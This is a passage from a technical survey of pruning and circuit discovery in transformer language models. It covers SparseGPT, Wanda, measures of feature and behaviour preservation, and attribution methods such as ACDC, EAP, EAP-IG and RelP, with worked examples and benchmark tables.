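Of the remaining possible causes, they most suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's gradients, which makes the result depend on the axes. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4). Ordinary gradient descent moves directly against it in any axes. Adam's first step has about the same size in both coordinates, so it moves against (1, 1). In axes where the same gradient is (5, 0), Adam would move directly against it. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, an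 online follow-up, explains that rotating a network's parameters before training and rotating them back afterwards gives the same model as training without the rotation if one uses gradient descent, but a different model if one uses Adam.

Later experiments support this explanation. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on modular addition. Both models in a pair initially computed the same function, but one had the queries and keys of each head rotated. With Adam, their outputs diverged at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as after a tiny random change to the weights. By the end of training, their combined query-key matrices differed by 56 percent. With gradient descent, the two models stayed equivalent up to numerical error. This experiment concerns the axes inside heads. *S2D* (2026) also reviews evidence that models trained with Adam develop extreme activation outliers,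 while models trained with gradient descent have far milder ones.

The ordinary coordinates of a trained transformer therefore differ from randomly chosen axes, and pruning weights in them is not arbitrary. But this difference seems to be mostly a side effect of the training algorithm, and a coordinate with large values or many surviving weights need not correspond to a meaningful feature.

### Why scattered zeros rarely save time

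A GPU multiplies matrices in dense blocks, or tiles. It copies each tile into fast memory on the chip and passes it to Tensor Cores, units built for multiplying such blocks. A tile can be as large as 128 × 256, or 32,768 numbers. If 1 percent of the weights remain, scattered at random, each tile of that size still contains about 330 of them, so the GPU can't skip any tile. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) discuss the inefficiency of this kind of sparsity in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, where they train language models with mostly zero weights.

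A GPU could use its other arithmetic units, which don't need tiles, but they are much slower. Gao and colleagues report that Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its Tensor Cores and about 60 trillion on its other units. Based on these speeds alone, skipping zeros on the slower units would be faster once fewer than about 6 percent of the weights remained. In their tests, it was faster only below 1 percent. They argue that specialised hardware would not remove the disadvantage, because sending each weight to the right place individually takes up space on the chip.

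Nvidia's hardware supports a compromise called 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The regular pattern lets the Tensor Cores skip half the multiplications, for at most a twofold speed-up. Gao and colleagues generally measured smaller speed-ups.

Removing filters, neurons or heads avoids the problem. Removing half of an MLP's neurons leaves two dense matrices, each half its original size, and halves the number of multiplications. Speed hardly matters to a researcher who only wants to study a circuit, because the masked model can run at full size with zeros in place of the removed weights.

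### One-shot weight pruning in language models

In 2023 two methods made it practical to prune single weights in large language models without retraining. The first was SparseGPT. Frantar and Alistarh treat each linear layer as a separate problem. They record the layer's inputs X on sample text, then look for a mask M and new weights Ŵ that make

‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

as small as possible, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The pruned layer should give nearly the same outputs as the original one. An exact solution would take too long, so SparseGPT approximates it, removing weights column by column and adjusting the ones that remain.

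Suppose two inputs are always equal and have weights 2 and 1. SparseGPT can remove the second weight and raise the first to about 3, which hardly changes the output. But the weight of 3 was not in the original model, so the pruned network is not a circuit in the strict sense. On the 175-billion-parameter OPT model, SparseGPT removed 50 to 60 percent of the weights with little loss of accuracy. Magnitude pruning preserved accuracy only when it removed no more than about 10 percent of the weights, and the model collapsed beyond 30 percent.

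Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda, which leaves the surviving weights unchanged. It gives the weight from input j to output i the score

S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over all tokens in the sample text. The scores need no gradients. Like SNIP scores, they protect a small weight on a very large input, which matters in models with outliers. If every input had the same norm, Wanda would remove the same weights from each row as magnitude pruning.

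Sun and colleagues compared the methods on seven tasks, each time removing half the weights, either anywhere or in fixed patterns. A 4:8 pattern has four zeros in every eight neighbouring weights. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The unpruned models score 60.0 (LLaMA 7B) and 67.1 (LLaMA-2 70B).

| Model and pattern | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, anywhere | 46.9 | 54.9 | 54.2 |
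| LLaMA 7B, 4:8 | 46.0 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| LLaMA 7B, 2:4 | 44.7 | 50.6 | 48.5 |
| LLaMA-2 70B, anywhere | 60.9 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| LLaMA-2 70B, 4:8 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| LLaMA-2 70B, 2:4 | 60.0 | 63.9 | 64.1 |

Every row keeps the same share of weights, so the differences between patterns come from restricting where the zeros can go. Even these mild restrictions worsen results by several points, although the larger model is affected less. Ashkboos and colleagues report better text prediction from SliceGPT than from 2:4 pruning, but they remove at most 30 percent of the model with SliceGPT, so the comparison doesn't show that structured pruning is better at equal size. Structured pruning is still used. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes Wanda as competitive with SparseGPT, but compresses its own Polish language model by structured pruning followed by distillation, in which a smaller model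 learns to imitate a larger one.

Although Wanda was not designed for feature-preserving pruning, it in effect treats every output of every linear layer as a feature to preserve. If the feature is the output of row i of W, its gradient with respect to W_ij is input j, so the SNIP score on one token is |W_ij × input j|. Wanda combines these scores over all tokens by taking the square root of their summed squares.

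Wanda doesn't extract circuits by itself. It ranks weights separately for each output and removes the same fraction from each. Sun and colleagues found that this worked better in language models than ranking weights across a whole layer, though not in image classifiers. At 50 percent sparsity, every neuron keeps half its inputs, even if it has nothing to do with the feature a researcher wants to isolate. Removing those unrelated neurons requires a score that measures their effect on the feature, such as the gradient scores that Hamblin and colleagues used.

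## What does it mean to preserve a feature in a transformer?

To score the parts of a transformer by their effect on a feature, one first has to define the feature's value and decide how much it may change. This means choosing the feature, the token positions at which to read it, the inputs, and the measure of closeness. Changing any of these choices can change the resulting circuit.

### Features, positions and inputs

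A feature can be the activation of an MLP neuron, a direction in the residual stream at a given layer, or a learned feature. Learned features usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of thousands. The SAE sets weak values to zero, so learned features are not quite projections, and a small change near the cut-off can switch one on or off.

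For a direction v, let h_t(x; θ) be the residual stream at token t of text x in a model with weights θ. The feature then has one value per token:

f_t(x; θ) = h_t(x; θ) · v

The objective that Hamblin and colleagues used for image networks becomes a sum over texts and tokens. The aim is to find the pruned weights θ′ that minimise

Σ_i Σ_{t ∈ T_i} |f_t(x_i; θ) − f_t(x_i; θ′)|

where T_i is the set of positions that count in text x_i. The limit on the number of parts and the ban on retraining stay the same. If the mask removes edges rather than weights, θ′ stands for the model with those edges ablated.

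An image filter also produces many values per input, and Hamblin and colleagues summed their absolute values to get a single number from which to compute gradients. In text, one position often matters much more than the rest. For example, a direction that carries the answer to an IOI prompt matters at the last word, where the model makes its prediction, so T_i could be just that position. The circuit would still include components that act at earlier tokens, because attention heads move information from those tokens to the last one.

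Summing the error over all tokens can favor a circuit that has lost a rare feature. Suppose a feature has the value 5 at one token in 1,000 and 0 everywhere else. An empty circuit that always gives 0 has a total absolute error of 5. A circuit that gives the correct 5, but 0.01 at each of the other 999 tokens, has a larger total error of 9.99. Giving more weight to the tokens where the feature is active, or using a different measure, can avoid this problem.

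The choice of inputs matters because a feature can have one role on task prompts and other roles elsewhere. Gao and colleagues extracted a circuit that determines whether a model closes a Python string with a single or a double quotation mark. When they examined the circuit's nodes across all the training text, only some still had a single clear meaning. A circuit that preserves one of the others on quotation-mark prompts may not preserve it on ordinary code.

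### How close is close enough?

Suppose a feature f has the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 at four tokens, and a later unit computes ReLU(f − 1.6), so it fires only when f is above 1.6. The table compares three circuits. The normalised error is the sum of the absolute differences between the circuit's values of f and the original values, divided by the sum of the original absolute values. The downstream error is the same calculation for the later unit's output when the circuit's values of f are put into the full model.

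| | Values of f | Correlation | Normalised error | Later unit's output | Downstream error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0, 1, 2, 3 | – | – | 0, 0, 0.4, 1.4 | – |
| Circuit A | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Circuit B | 0.2, 0.9, 2.1, 2.9 | 0.995 | 0.08 | 0, 0, 0.5, 1.3 | 0.11 |
| Circuit C | 1, 0, 2, 3 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0, 0, 0.4, 1.4 | 0 |

Correlation ranks circuit A first, although A silences the later unit completely. A researcher could correct A by doubling its values, but the only such correction built into the rest of the model is the normalisation step before the next component. This step undoes the change if pruning halves the whole residual stream, but it does not restore the feature if pruning halves the stream only along v. The normalised error can therefore depend on whether one reads the feature before or after normalisation.

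Correlation also ignores constant shifts. If a head always adds 2 along v, zero-ablating it lowers all four values by 2. The correlation is still 1, but the normalised error is 8/6, or 1.33. Because Hamblin and colleagues take the absolute value of the correlation, a circuit that gives 0, −1, −2 and −3 would also get a perfect score. In a transformer, reversing a direction that feeds the logits could make the model favour the wrong answer, so it is safer to keep the sign.

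Circuit C swaps the first two values. This does not affect the later unit, because both values are below 1.6, but it would affect a unit that fires above 0.5. A downstream measure therefore depends on which later components it includes, and the model's final output is often the safest choice. Correlation is enough to find out what a circuit responds to, but the absolute or downstream error is more informative if the rest of the model has to use the circuit's values.

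### Preserving behaviour instead

Most work on transformer circuits skips internal features and tries to preserve the model's output on a task. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities p that the full model gives to every possible next token y with the probabilities q from the circuit:

KL = Σ_y p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y))

It is 0 when the two agree exactly. The logit margin is the logit difference from the IOI task, and task accuracy measures only whether the correct answer scores highest.

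The measures can give conflicting results. Here are two possible circuits for an IOI prompt whose right answer is Mary. For simplicity, the relative probabilities of the other tokens stay the same.

| | Mary | John | All other tokens | Logit margin | Right name wins | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.79 | yes | – |
| Circuit D | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 1.79 | yes | 0.25 |
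| Circuit E | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.06 | yes | 0.18 |

Circuit D preserves the choice between the names perfectly, while circuit E has almost lost it. E nevertheless has a lower KL divergence from the full model, because D moves a lot of probability to other words.

*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. It accepts the measure for compression, but argues that a circuit should not score lower for changes outside its task. How convincing this is depends on the task. Circuit D is perfect if the task is to pick the right name out of two, but if the task is to predict the next word, it has lost some of the required ability to predict that a name belongs there. KL divergence also avoids the need to decide in advance which answers matter.

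The logit margin is sensitive to gradual changes and converts directly into odds. A margin of 1.79, for example, means that Mary is six times as likely as John. Yu and colleagues object that people don't use language models for their raw logits, and that a few extreme prompts can dominate the average. Margins of 10, −1, −1 and −1 average 1.75, even though the model gets three of the four prompts wrong.

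They prefer accuracy, which they call functional faithfulness, because it most directly measures whether the circuit can do the task. Their method, DiscoGP, trains the circuit to reproduce the full model's answers, including its mistakes. But accuracy gives circuit E a perfect score for a lead of only two percentage points, so it works best alongside a measure of the lead's size.

### Why one does not guarantee the other

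A circuit can preserve behaviour without preserving a particular feature. The task may not use that feature, or the model may have another way to compute the same answer. The feature can also change in ways that don't affect any later component, as in circuit C.

Conversely, a circuit may compute a feature perfectly in layer 5 but lack the heads that read it, so the feature never reaches the output. Even when the pruned model keeps nearly everything, small errors can change its prediction. Suppose two tokens have logits of 20 and 19.5, and pruning changes these to 19.5 and 20. The cosine similarity of the two pairs, which measures how closely they point in the same direction, is 0.9997. Yet the first token's probability falls from 62 to 38 percent, making the second token more likely.

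He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, removed one layer at a time from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and compared the vectors before and after. In most layers, the residual stream and the logits kept a high cosine similarity, but the probabilities varied much more. In a long answer, the model also has to continue from its own earlier mistakes.

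The effect on whole tasks was large. The table gives average scores in percent for a version of Mistral-7B, another language model.

| | Multiple choice | Writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 69.3 | 22.3 |
| Without 8 attention layers | 69.8 | 13.2 |
| Without 8 MLP layers | 64.3 | 0.8 |

Multiple-choice tests only require a model to choose between a few options, so they can miss most of the damage. The similarity measurements can also miss damage because they compare whole vectors, and a vector with thousands of coordinates can keep nearly the same direction while a weak feature within it disappears.

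### Does the size of a value matter?

If a feature only needs to be on or off, a circuit can get its exact values wrong as long as they fall on the correct side of a threshold. Gao and colleagues tested this in the circuits of their weight-sparse models. At every node they put a step function that outputs one of two values, whichever is closer to the node's real activation:

output = l if x < (l + r)/2, otherwise r

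They fitted l and r separately for each node. The function left activations unchanged at first and gradually became a step function during training. They then measured how much worse the circuit performed its task.

Many circuits still worked with only two values per node, although the results were noisy. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights were generally easier to reduce in this way. Allowing more nonzero weights also helped, even though it makes circuits bigger, so smaller circuits do not necessarily have simpler values.

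Some nodes need more than two values. In a task about closing Python lists, the model must predict either one closing bracket or two. One node in this task has three meaningful levels: outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. Restricting it to two values would merge two of these cases. The values of other nodes rise steadily through the text, which helps attention heads favour recent tokens.

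In the list circuit, the exact size of a value also explains a mistake that an on/off description of nesting would miss. One head averages an open-bracket signal over the whole text so far and writes the result to the residual stream, where a larger value means deeper nesting. In simplified form, a flat list with one open bracket among 10 tokens gives 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2. But two open brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, less than the flat list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the full model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

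For these reasons, they list features that cannot be reduced to two values as a limitation of their explanations. Fully explaining such a feature means explaining how strongly it activates as well as when. Causal scrubbing, a strict test of circuit explanations, requires any two values that supposedly mean the same thing to be interchangeable, and only some of their circuits come close to meeting that requirement.

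Evidence from SAEs is mixed as well. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that text classifiers using only whether each SAE feature was on or off did better than classifiers using the model's raw activations. But classifying text is easier than reproducing a model's activations. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs whose features could only be 0 or 1, because many ordinary SAE features are interpretable only when strongly active. The binary features were easier to interpret but reconstructed the activations less accurately, and more of them were active almost all the time with no clear meaning. After adjusting for how often features fired, ordinary SAEs were slightly more interpretable. It is therefore safer to preserve a feature's magnitude unless a test shows that two levels are enough.

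### What ordinary pruning does to features

Engineers who prune for size usually check only the model's output. Several recent studies measured what happens inside.

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) comes closest to the definition of feature preservation above. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.) Duan ran the original and compressed models on the same tokens, read both with the same unchanged SAE, and calculated the correlation between each feature's activations in the two models. Among features active on more than 0.1 percent of tokens, the study counted those with a correlation above 0.9 as surviving.

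| Model | Weights removed | Rise in perplexity | Features above 0.9 | Features from 0.5 to 0.9 | Features below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 17.5% | 13.5% | 61.0% | 38.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.2% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 61.2% | 0.2% |

Magnitude pruning removed only about a sixth of the weights in the attention and MLP layers, yet most features in the larger model fell below the cut-off, though few were lost altogether. The number of features that count as surviving depends heavily on the cut-off. In a related test on Pythia, Duan rounded the weights to 6 bits instead of pruning them, and 80 percent of features survived at a cut-off of 0.8 but only 44 percent at 0.95. Like circuit A, a feature whose values had all halved would still count as surviving.

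Rounding can also improve prediction while making features worse. With 7-bit weights, Gemma's perplexity fell by 5.6 percent, but 18.7 percent of its features dropped below 0.9. Pruning and rounding to 6 bits mostly damaged the same features, and the rounding damaged weak features most.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained new SAEs on the pruned models. They counted a feature as surviving if its direction and one in the new SAE were each other's best match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When they removed 30 percent of Gemma 2 2B's weights, 79 percent of features survived Wanda pruning and 21 percent survived magnitude pruning.

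These percentages may be too high, because the SAEs for the original and pruned models were trained from the same random seed, and some of their directions may match because they started out alike. By the same test, two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting weights shared only about 1 to 4 percent of their features. The shared seed could also help explain why rare features survived much better than common ones, since a feature that seldom fires gets few updates in training and may stay near its starting point. It is probably not the whole explanation, because Duan used a single fixed SAE and also found more damage among features that fired often.

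Borobia and colleagues also compared the 100 best-preserved features with the 100 worst-preserved by removing them one at a time. Removing features from either group had almost the same effect on the model's output, which suggests that a feature's survival is only weakly related to its importance. But each test also replaced the model's activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. If the effects were measured against the untouched model, the reconstruction error could have hidden any difference between the groups.

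An SAE trained on the original model can often still reconstruct the activations of a pruned one. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B with Wanda and found that the original SAEs worked nearly as well as newly trained ones. But good reconstruction is only weak evidence that a model's features were preserved. In Gemma 3 1B, Borobia and colleagues found that an existing SAE left 1.1 percent of the variation in the activations unexplained before pruning and 2.4 percent after Wanda removed half the weights. The same pruning raised the model's perplexity from 64 to 34,020, so the model could barely predict text.

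Another approach is to test whether the pruned model still represents a particular kind of information. In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are small classifiers, to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct. After Wanda removed half the weights, the probes were less accurate on every set of statements. Removing 65 percent reduced the separation between true and false much more. The researchers trained new probes on the pruned model, so a change in the direction that represents truth cannot by itself explain the loss. A probe trained on the original model would be a stricter test, because it would check whether the original direction still separates true statements from false ones.

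Leaving a component's weights alone does not preserve what it computes. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) removed 30 percent of GPT-2's MLP neurons, chosen by the size of their weights. All 26 heads of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit were still in place, but accuracy fell from 94.8 to 17.7 percent. The heads that normally copy the right name to the output added 3.58 to the logit margin before pruning and subtracted 1.10 from it afterward. After pruning, one of these heads put 65 percent of its attention on the wrong name and 5 percent on the right one.

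This model would not have stood out by its perplexity, which rose from 11.5 to 74.6. A model with 30 percent of its heads removed at random had a higher perplexity, 140.1, yet scored better on IOI, at 36.4 percent. The cause is less certain, because Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the reversal to the loss of the largest neurons but describe a method that removes the smallest.

Pruning can also affect explanations based on the input text. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models and tested them on eight datasets. They used two standard methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, to score how much each input token contributed to an answer. If the scores are right, deleting the highest-scoring tokens should sharply reduce the model's confidence, and keeping only those tokens should reduce it very little. Accuracy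 often held up after pruning while the explanations did worse on these checks, and the models' confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. The scores cover only input tokens, so they do not show which internal features changed. Part of the decline may also come from LIME and SHAP working less well on pruned models.

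## How do ablation tests and gradient scores pick out a circuit?

After deciding what to preserve, a researcher looks for a small set of edges that preserves it. One can ablate edges one at a time and measure the damage, or use gradients to estimate the effect of every ablation at once, as Hamblin and colleagues did for kernels.

### Ablating one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated the one-at-a-time tests with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). Its inputs are a graph of the model, a set of task prompts, an altered version of each prompt and a threshold τ.

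1. Run the model on the altered prompts and store every activation. Start with a circuit that contains all the edges.
2. Take one edge into the output node, replace what it carries with the stored value, and run the model on the original prompts.
3. Calculate the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's. If removing the edge raises it by less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
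4. Test the node's other incoming edges in the same way, then move back through the graph node by node.

Working backward also clears away dead ends, because ACDC removes every incoming edge of a component that has lost all its outgoing ones.

Step 3 measures the rise in divergence from the current circuit, so small increases can add up. With a threshold of 0.01, ACDC could accept 1,000 removals that each raise the divergence by 0.009, for a total of 9. A lower threshold gives a larger and usually more faithful circuit.

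On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was less reliable on other tasks. Conmy and colleagues tested it on two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, so they knew the right circuits. ACDC did poorly on both with interchange ablation but recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation. On IOI, it missed the heads that lower the right name's logit unless it used KL divergence and a very small threshold.

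ACDC also becomes slow on large models because it runs the model once for every edge. Each component can read from every earlier one, so the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model from Meta, about 118 times as many as in GPT-2 small. At one run per second, ACDC would take about 9 hours on GPT-2 small and 45 days on CodeLlama-13B. Each run of CodeLlama-13B also takes about 100 times as much arithmetic.

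### Estimating every ablation at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these runs with a linear estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, adapted it from a method by Neel Nanda. Let m be the task measure, such as the logit difference, and let z_u and z′_u be component u's outputs on the original and altered prompts. Ablating the edge from u to v changes v's input by z′_u − z_u. If m responds roughly linearly, then

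change in m ≈ (z′_u − z_u) · ∂m/∂(input of v)

The gradient score is the first-order term of a Taylor series. If u's output changes by (−1, 2) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.1), the estimated change is −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3.

Component v takes the sum of its incoming edges as input, so those edges all share the same gradient. One backward pass therefore gives the gradients for the whole graph, and two forward passes give all the values of z and z′, so EAP needs only three passes regardless of the number of edges. It then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

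KL divergence cannot be used as m here. It is at its minimum before any ablation, so its gradient is zero and every edge would score 0.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on the IOI, docstring and greater-than tasks, and EAP was better at recovering the hand-found circuits on two of the three. However, its estimates of ablation effects were not very accurate. On docstring, they explained only 27 percent of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice as large. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most of the edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone.

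### Using a feature as the measure

If the replacement value z′_u is zero, the size of the EAP score becomes

|z_u · ∂m/∂(input of v)|

This is activation times gradient, the same estimate as ActGrad. Hamblin and colleagues used the feature f as m in ActGrad. In EAP, unlike in ActGrad, positive and negative contributions within an edge can cancel.

The same substitution works in a transformer. For a feature f_t = h_t · v, where v is now a direction in the residual stream, the score of the edge from component u to component w is

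|(z′_u − z_u) · ∂f_t/∂(input of w)|

Components in later layers than the feature score zero because they cannot affect it. The residual stream is a sum, so replacing only a component's direct contribution to h_t changes f_t by exactly (z′_u − z_u) · v. Approximation errors arise only on indirect routes through other heads and MLPs.

Gradient scores must use the gradient of f itself. The preservation error |f − f′| is already at its minimum in the full model, so its gradient is as unhelpful as that of KL divergence. ACDC does not have this restriction and can use the preservation error in step 3.

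Zero replacements are also useful when there are no altered prompts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use them to score neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* because ordinary text seldom comes in matching pairs.

### When two inputs do the same job

Suppose a model computes y = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1.5. The sum is 3, well above the cap of 1, so a small change in either input does not change y, and both gradients are zero. Setting one input to zero leaves a sum of 1.5, which is still above the cap, so y stays at 1. Setting both to zero reduces y to 0.

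| Method | Result for a | Result for b | Circuit | Its value of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0 | 0 | empty | 0 |
| Ablating each input separately | 0 | 0 | empty | 0 |
| Greedy search, a first | removed | kept | b | 1 |
| Greedy search, b first | kept | removed | a | 1 |

The gradient scores here correctly estimate the effect of ablating each input alone. They fail because the effect of removing both inputs is not the sum of the separate effects. Exact ablation tests on the full model fail for the same reason.

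A greedy search like ACDC's does better because it tests b after removing a. Removing b as well would make y fall to 0, so the search keeps b. The resulting circuit gives the right output, but it doesn't show that either input can produce that output in the full model. The input that remains depends only on the order of the tests.

The order in which edges are tested can also affect the size of the circuit. Suppose y = min(1, a + b + c), with a = 1 and b = c = 0.5. A search that tests a first removes it and must then keep both b and c, while a search that tests b and c first keeps only a. ACDC normally tests edges from later layers first, and Conmy and colleagues found one case where changing the order changed their results.

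Such redundancy occurs in real models. In the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that copy the right name when the main heads are ablated.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this arrangement an OR gate and proves that removal tests cannot recover all of its inputs. A test that starts with the altered values everywhere and restores one input at a time can recover them all. In the example, restoring either a or b raises y from 0 to 1.

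But restoration tests miss the inputs to AND gates. If y = max(0, a + b − 2), again with a = b = 1.5, restoring only one input leaves y at 0, while removing one lowers y from 1 to 0. So finding all the inputs to both kinds of gate requires both removal and restoration tests.

### Integrated gradients

EAP measures the gradient only on the original prompt, where it may happen to be flat. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, average it over several points between the altered prompt and the original. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the two prompts' token embeddings and scores each edge as

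(z′_u − z_u) · (average gradient at the input of v over the blends)

In the first example, this amounts to raising a and b together from 0 to 1.5. y rises with a gradient of 1 for the first third of the way, then stays flat. The average gradient is 1/3, so each input scores 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5 in size, and the scores add up to the total change in y. Hanna and colleagues use five blends. With five evenly spaced points, only the first falls in the rising part, so each input would score 0.3, which is inaccurate but enough to show that both inputs matter.

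A variant from Samuel Marks and colleagues blends a component's own activations instead of the prompt. If a and b come from different layers, a moves from 0 to 1.5 while b stays at 1.5. The sum never drops below the cap, so both inputs score 0 again. This variant is also slower, because the computation it needs grows with the number of layers.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact ablation scores on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 0 is the model's performance on altered prompts and 1 is its normal performance.

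- **Subject–verb agreement:** EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. At 100 and 200 edges, nothing was left after the researchers deleted dead ends. EAP had given too low a score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which the task needs.
- **Naming a country from its capital:** EAP-IG beat EAP by at least 0.2 at every size. On greater-than, its lead was about 0.1 for small circuits.
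- **IOI:** Circuits from exact ablation scores quickly passed 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6 when they used the logit difference.
- **Naming a category, such as "gems" for diamonds:** With 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence matched the full model, and EAP got about halfway. Exact ablation scores did not reach full performance either, so Hanna and colleagues suspect that the EAP-IG circuit did well partly by omitting heads that lower performance.

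EAP-IG can use KL divergence because the gradient of KL divergence is not zero on the blended prompts. EAP-IG's scores always correlated above 0.8 with the exact ablation effects, and EAP's correlations were always lower. EAP still ranked the full list of edges more accurately, but EAP-IG was better at ranking the top 50 or so, which matter most to a small circuit.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, changes how the backward pass treats nonlinear steps. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The main rules are:

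- Treat a nonlinear function as multiplication by a fixed number, its output divided by its input.
- Hold attention percentages and the normalisation factor constant.
- Where a layer multiplies two values that both depend on the input, give each half the credit. If 2 × 3 = 6, ordinary activation × gradient credits 6 to both factors, or 12 in total.

The first rule treats min(1, a + b) as multiplication by 1/3, because the function turns a sum of 3 into 1. Each input then scores 0.5, as with exact integrated gradients, but RelP needs only one backward pass.

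Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with attribution patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact ablation effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. Arora and colleagues found that RelP beat ten-step integrated gradients in almost all their tests on Llama 3.1 8B. RelP needed only about 200 MLP neurons for near-perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement.

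The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. This may be because RelP holds attention percentages constant, so a component gets no credit for changing where a later head attends. Some heads in the IOI circuit work this way, steering the name-copying heads away from the repeated name. RelP also needs rules suited to each architecture, while an ordinary gradient does not.

Adding the second-order term of the Taylor series can also improve the estimate. Suppose m = a² and an ablation changes a from 3 to 0. The true change in m is −9. The gradient at a = 3 is 6, so the first-order estimate is 6 × (−3) = −18, twice the true change. The second-order term adds 9, which makes the estimate exact.

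In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compute this term with one additional backward pass. They divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score, here 9/18 = 0.5, and correct only the components with high scores. A version that splits the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, so correcting only for the curvature of the ablated neuron made the estimates worse.

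Such corrections improve estimates of single ablations, but they do not help with redundant inputs. In the capped sum, removing either input alone has no effect, so even an exact estimate would be 0.

### Which method leads?

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compare methods on IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions from the ARC dataset. They use four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. For each method they build circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the edges, and measure faithfulness as

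f = (m of circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of full model − m with everything ablated)

They report two summaries of the curve of f against circuit size. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, so it is higher for circuits that perform better, including those that outperform the full model. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so it increases when a circuit performs either worse or better than the full model. The table gives some CMD scores, where lower is better. The RelP scores come from Arora and colleagues, who later ran RelP on the same benchmark with Llama 3.1.

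| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact ablation of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
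| RelP | – | – | – | 0.11 | 0.15 |

EAP-IG with blended prompts had the best average on both CPR and CMD. Its lead on CMD was small. It averaged 0.068 across all 11 combinations of task and model, while plain EAP averaged 0.075. On Llama's five tasks, its average CMD was 0.10, worse than the 0.08 of both RelP and plain EAP.

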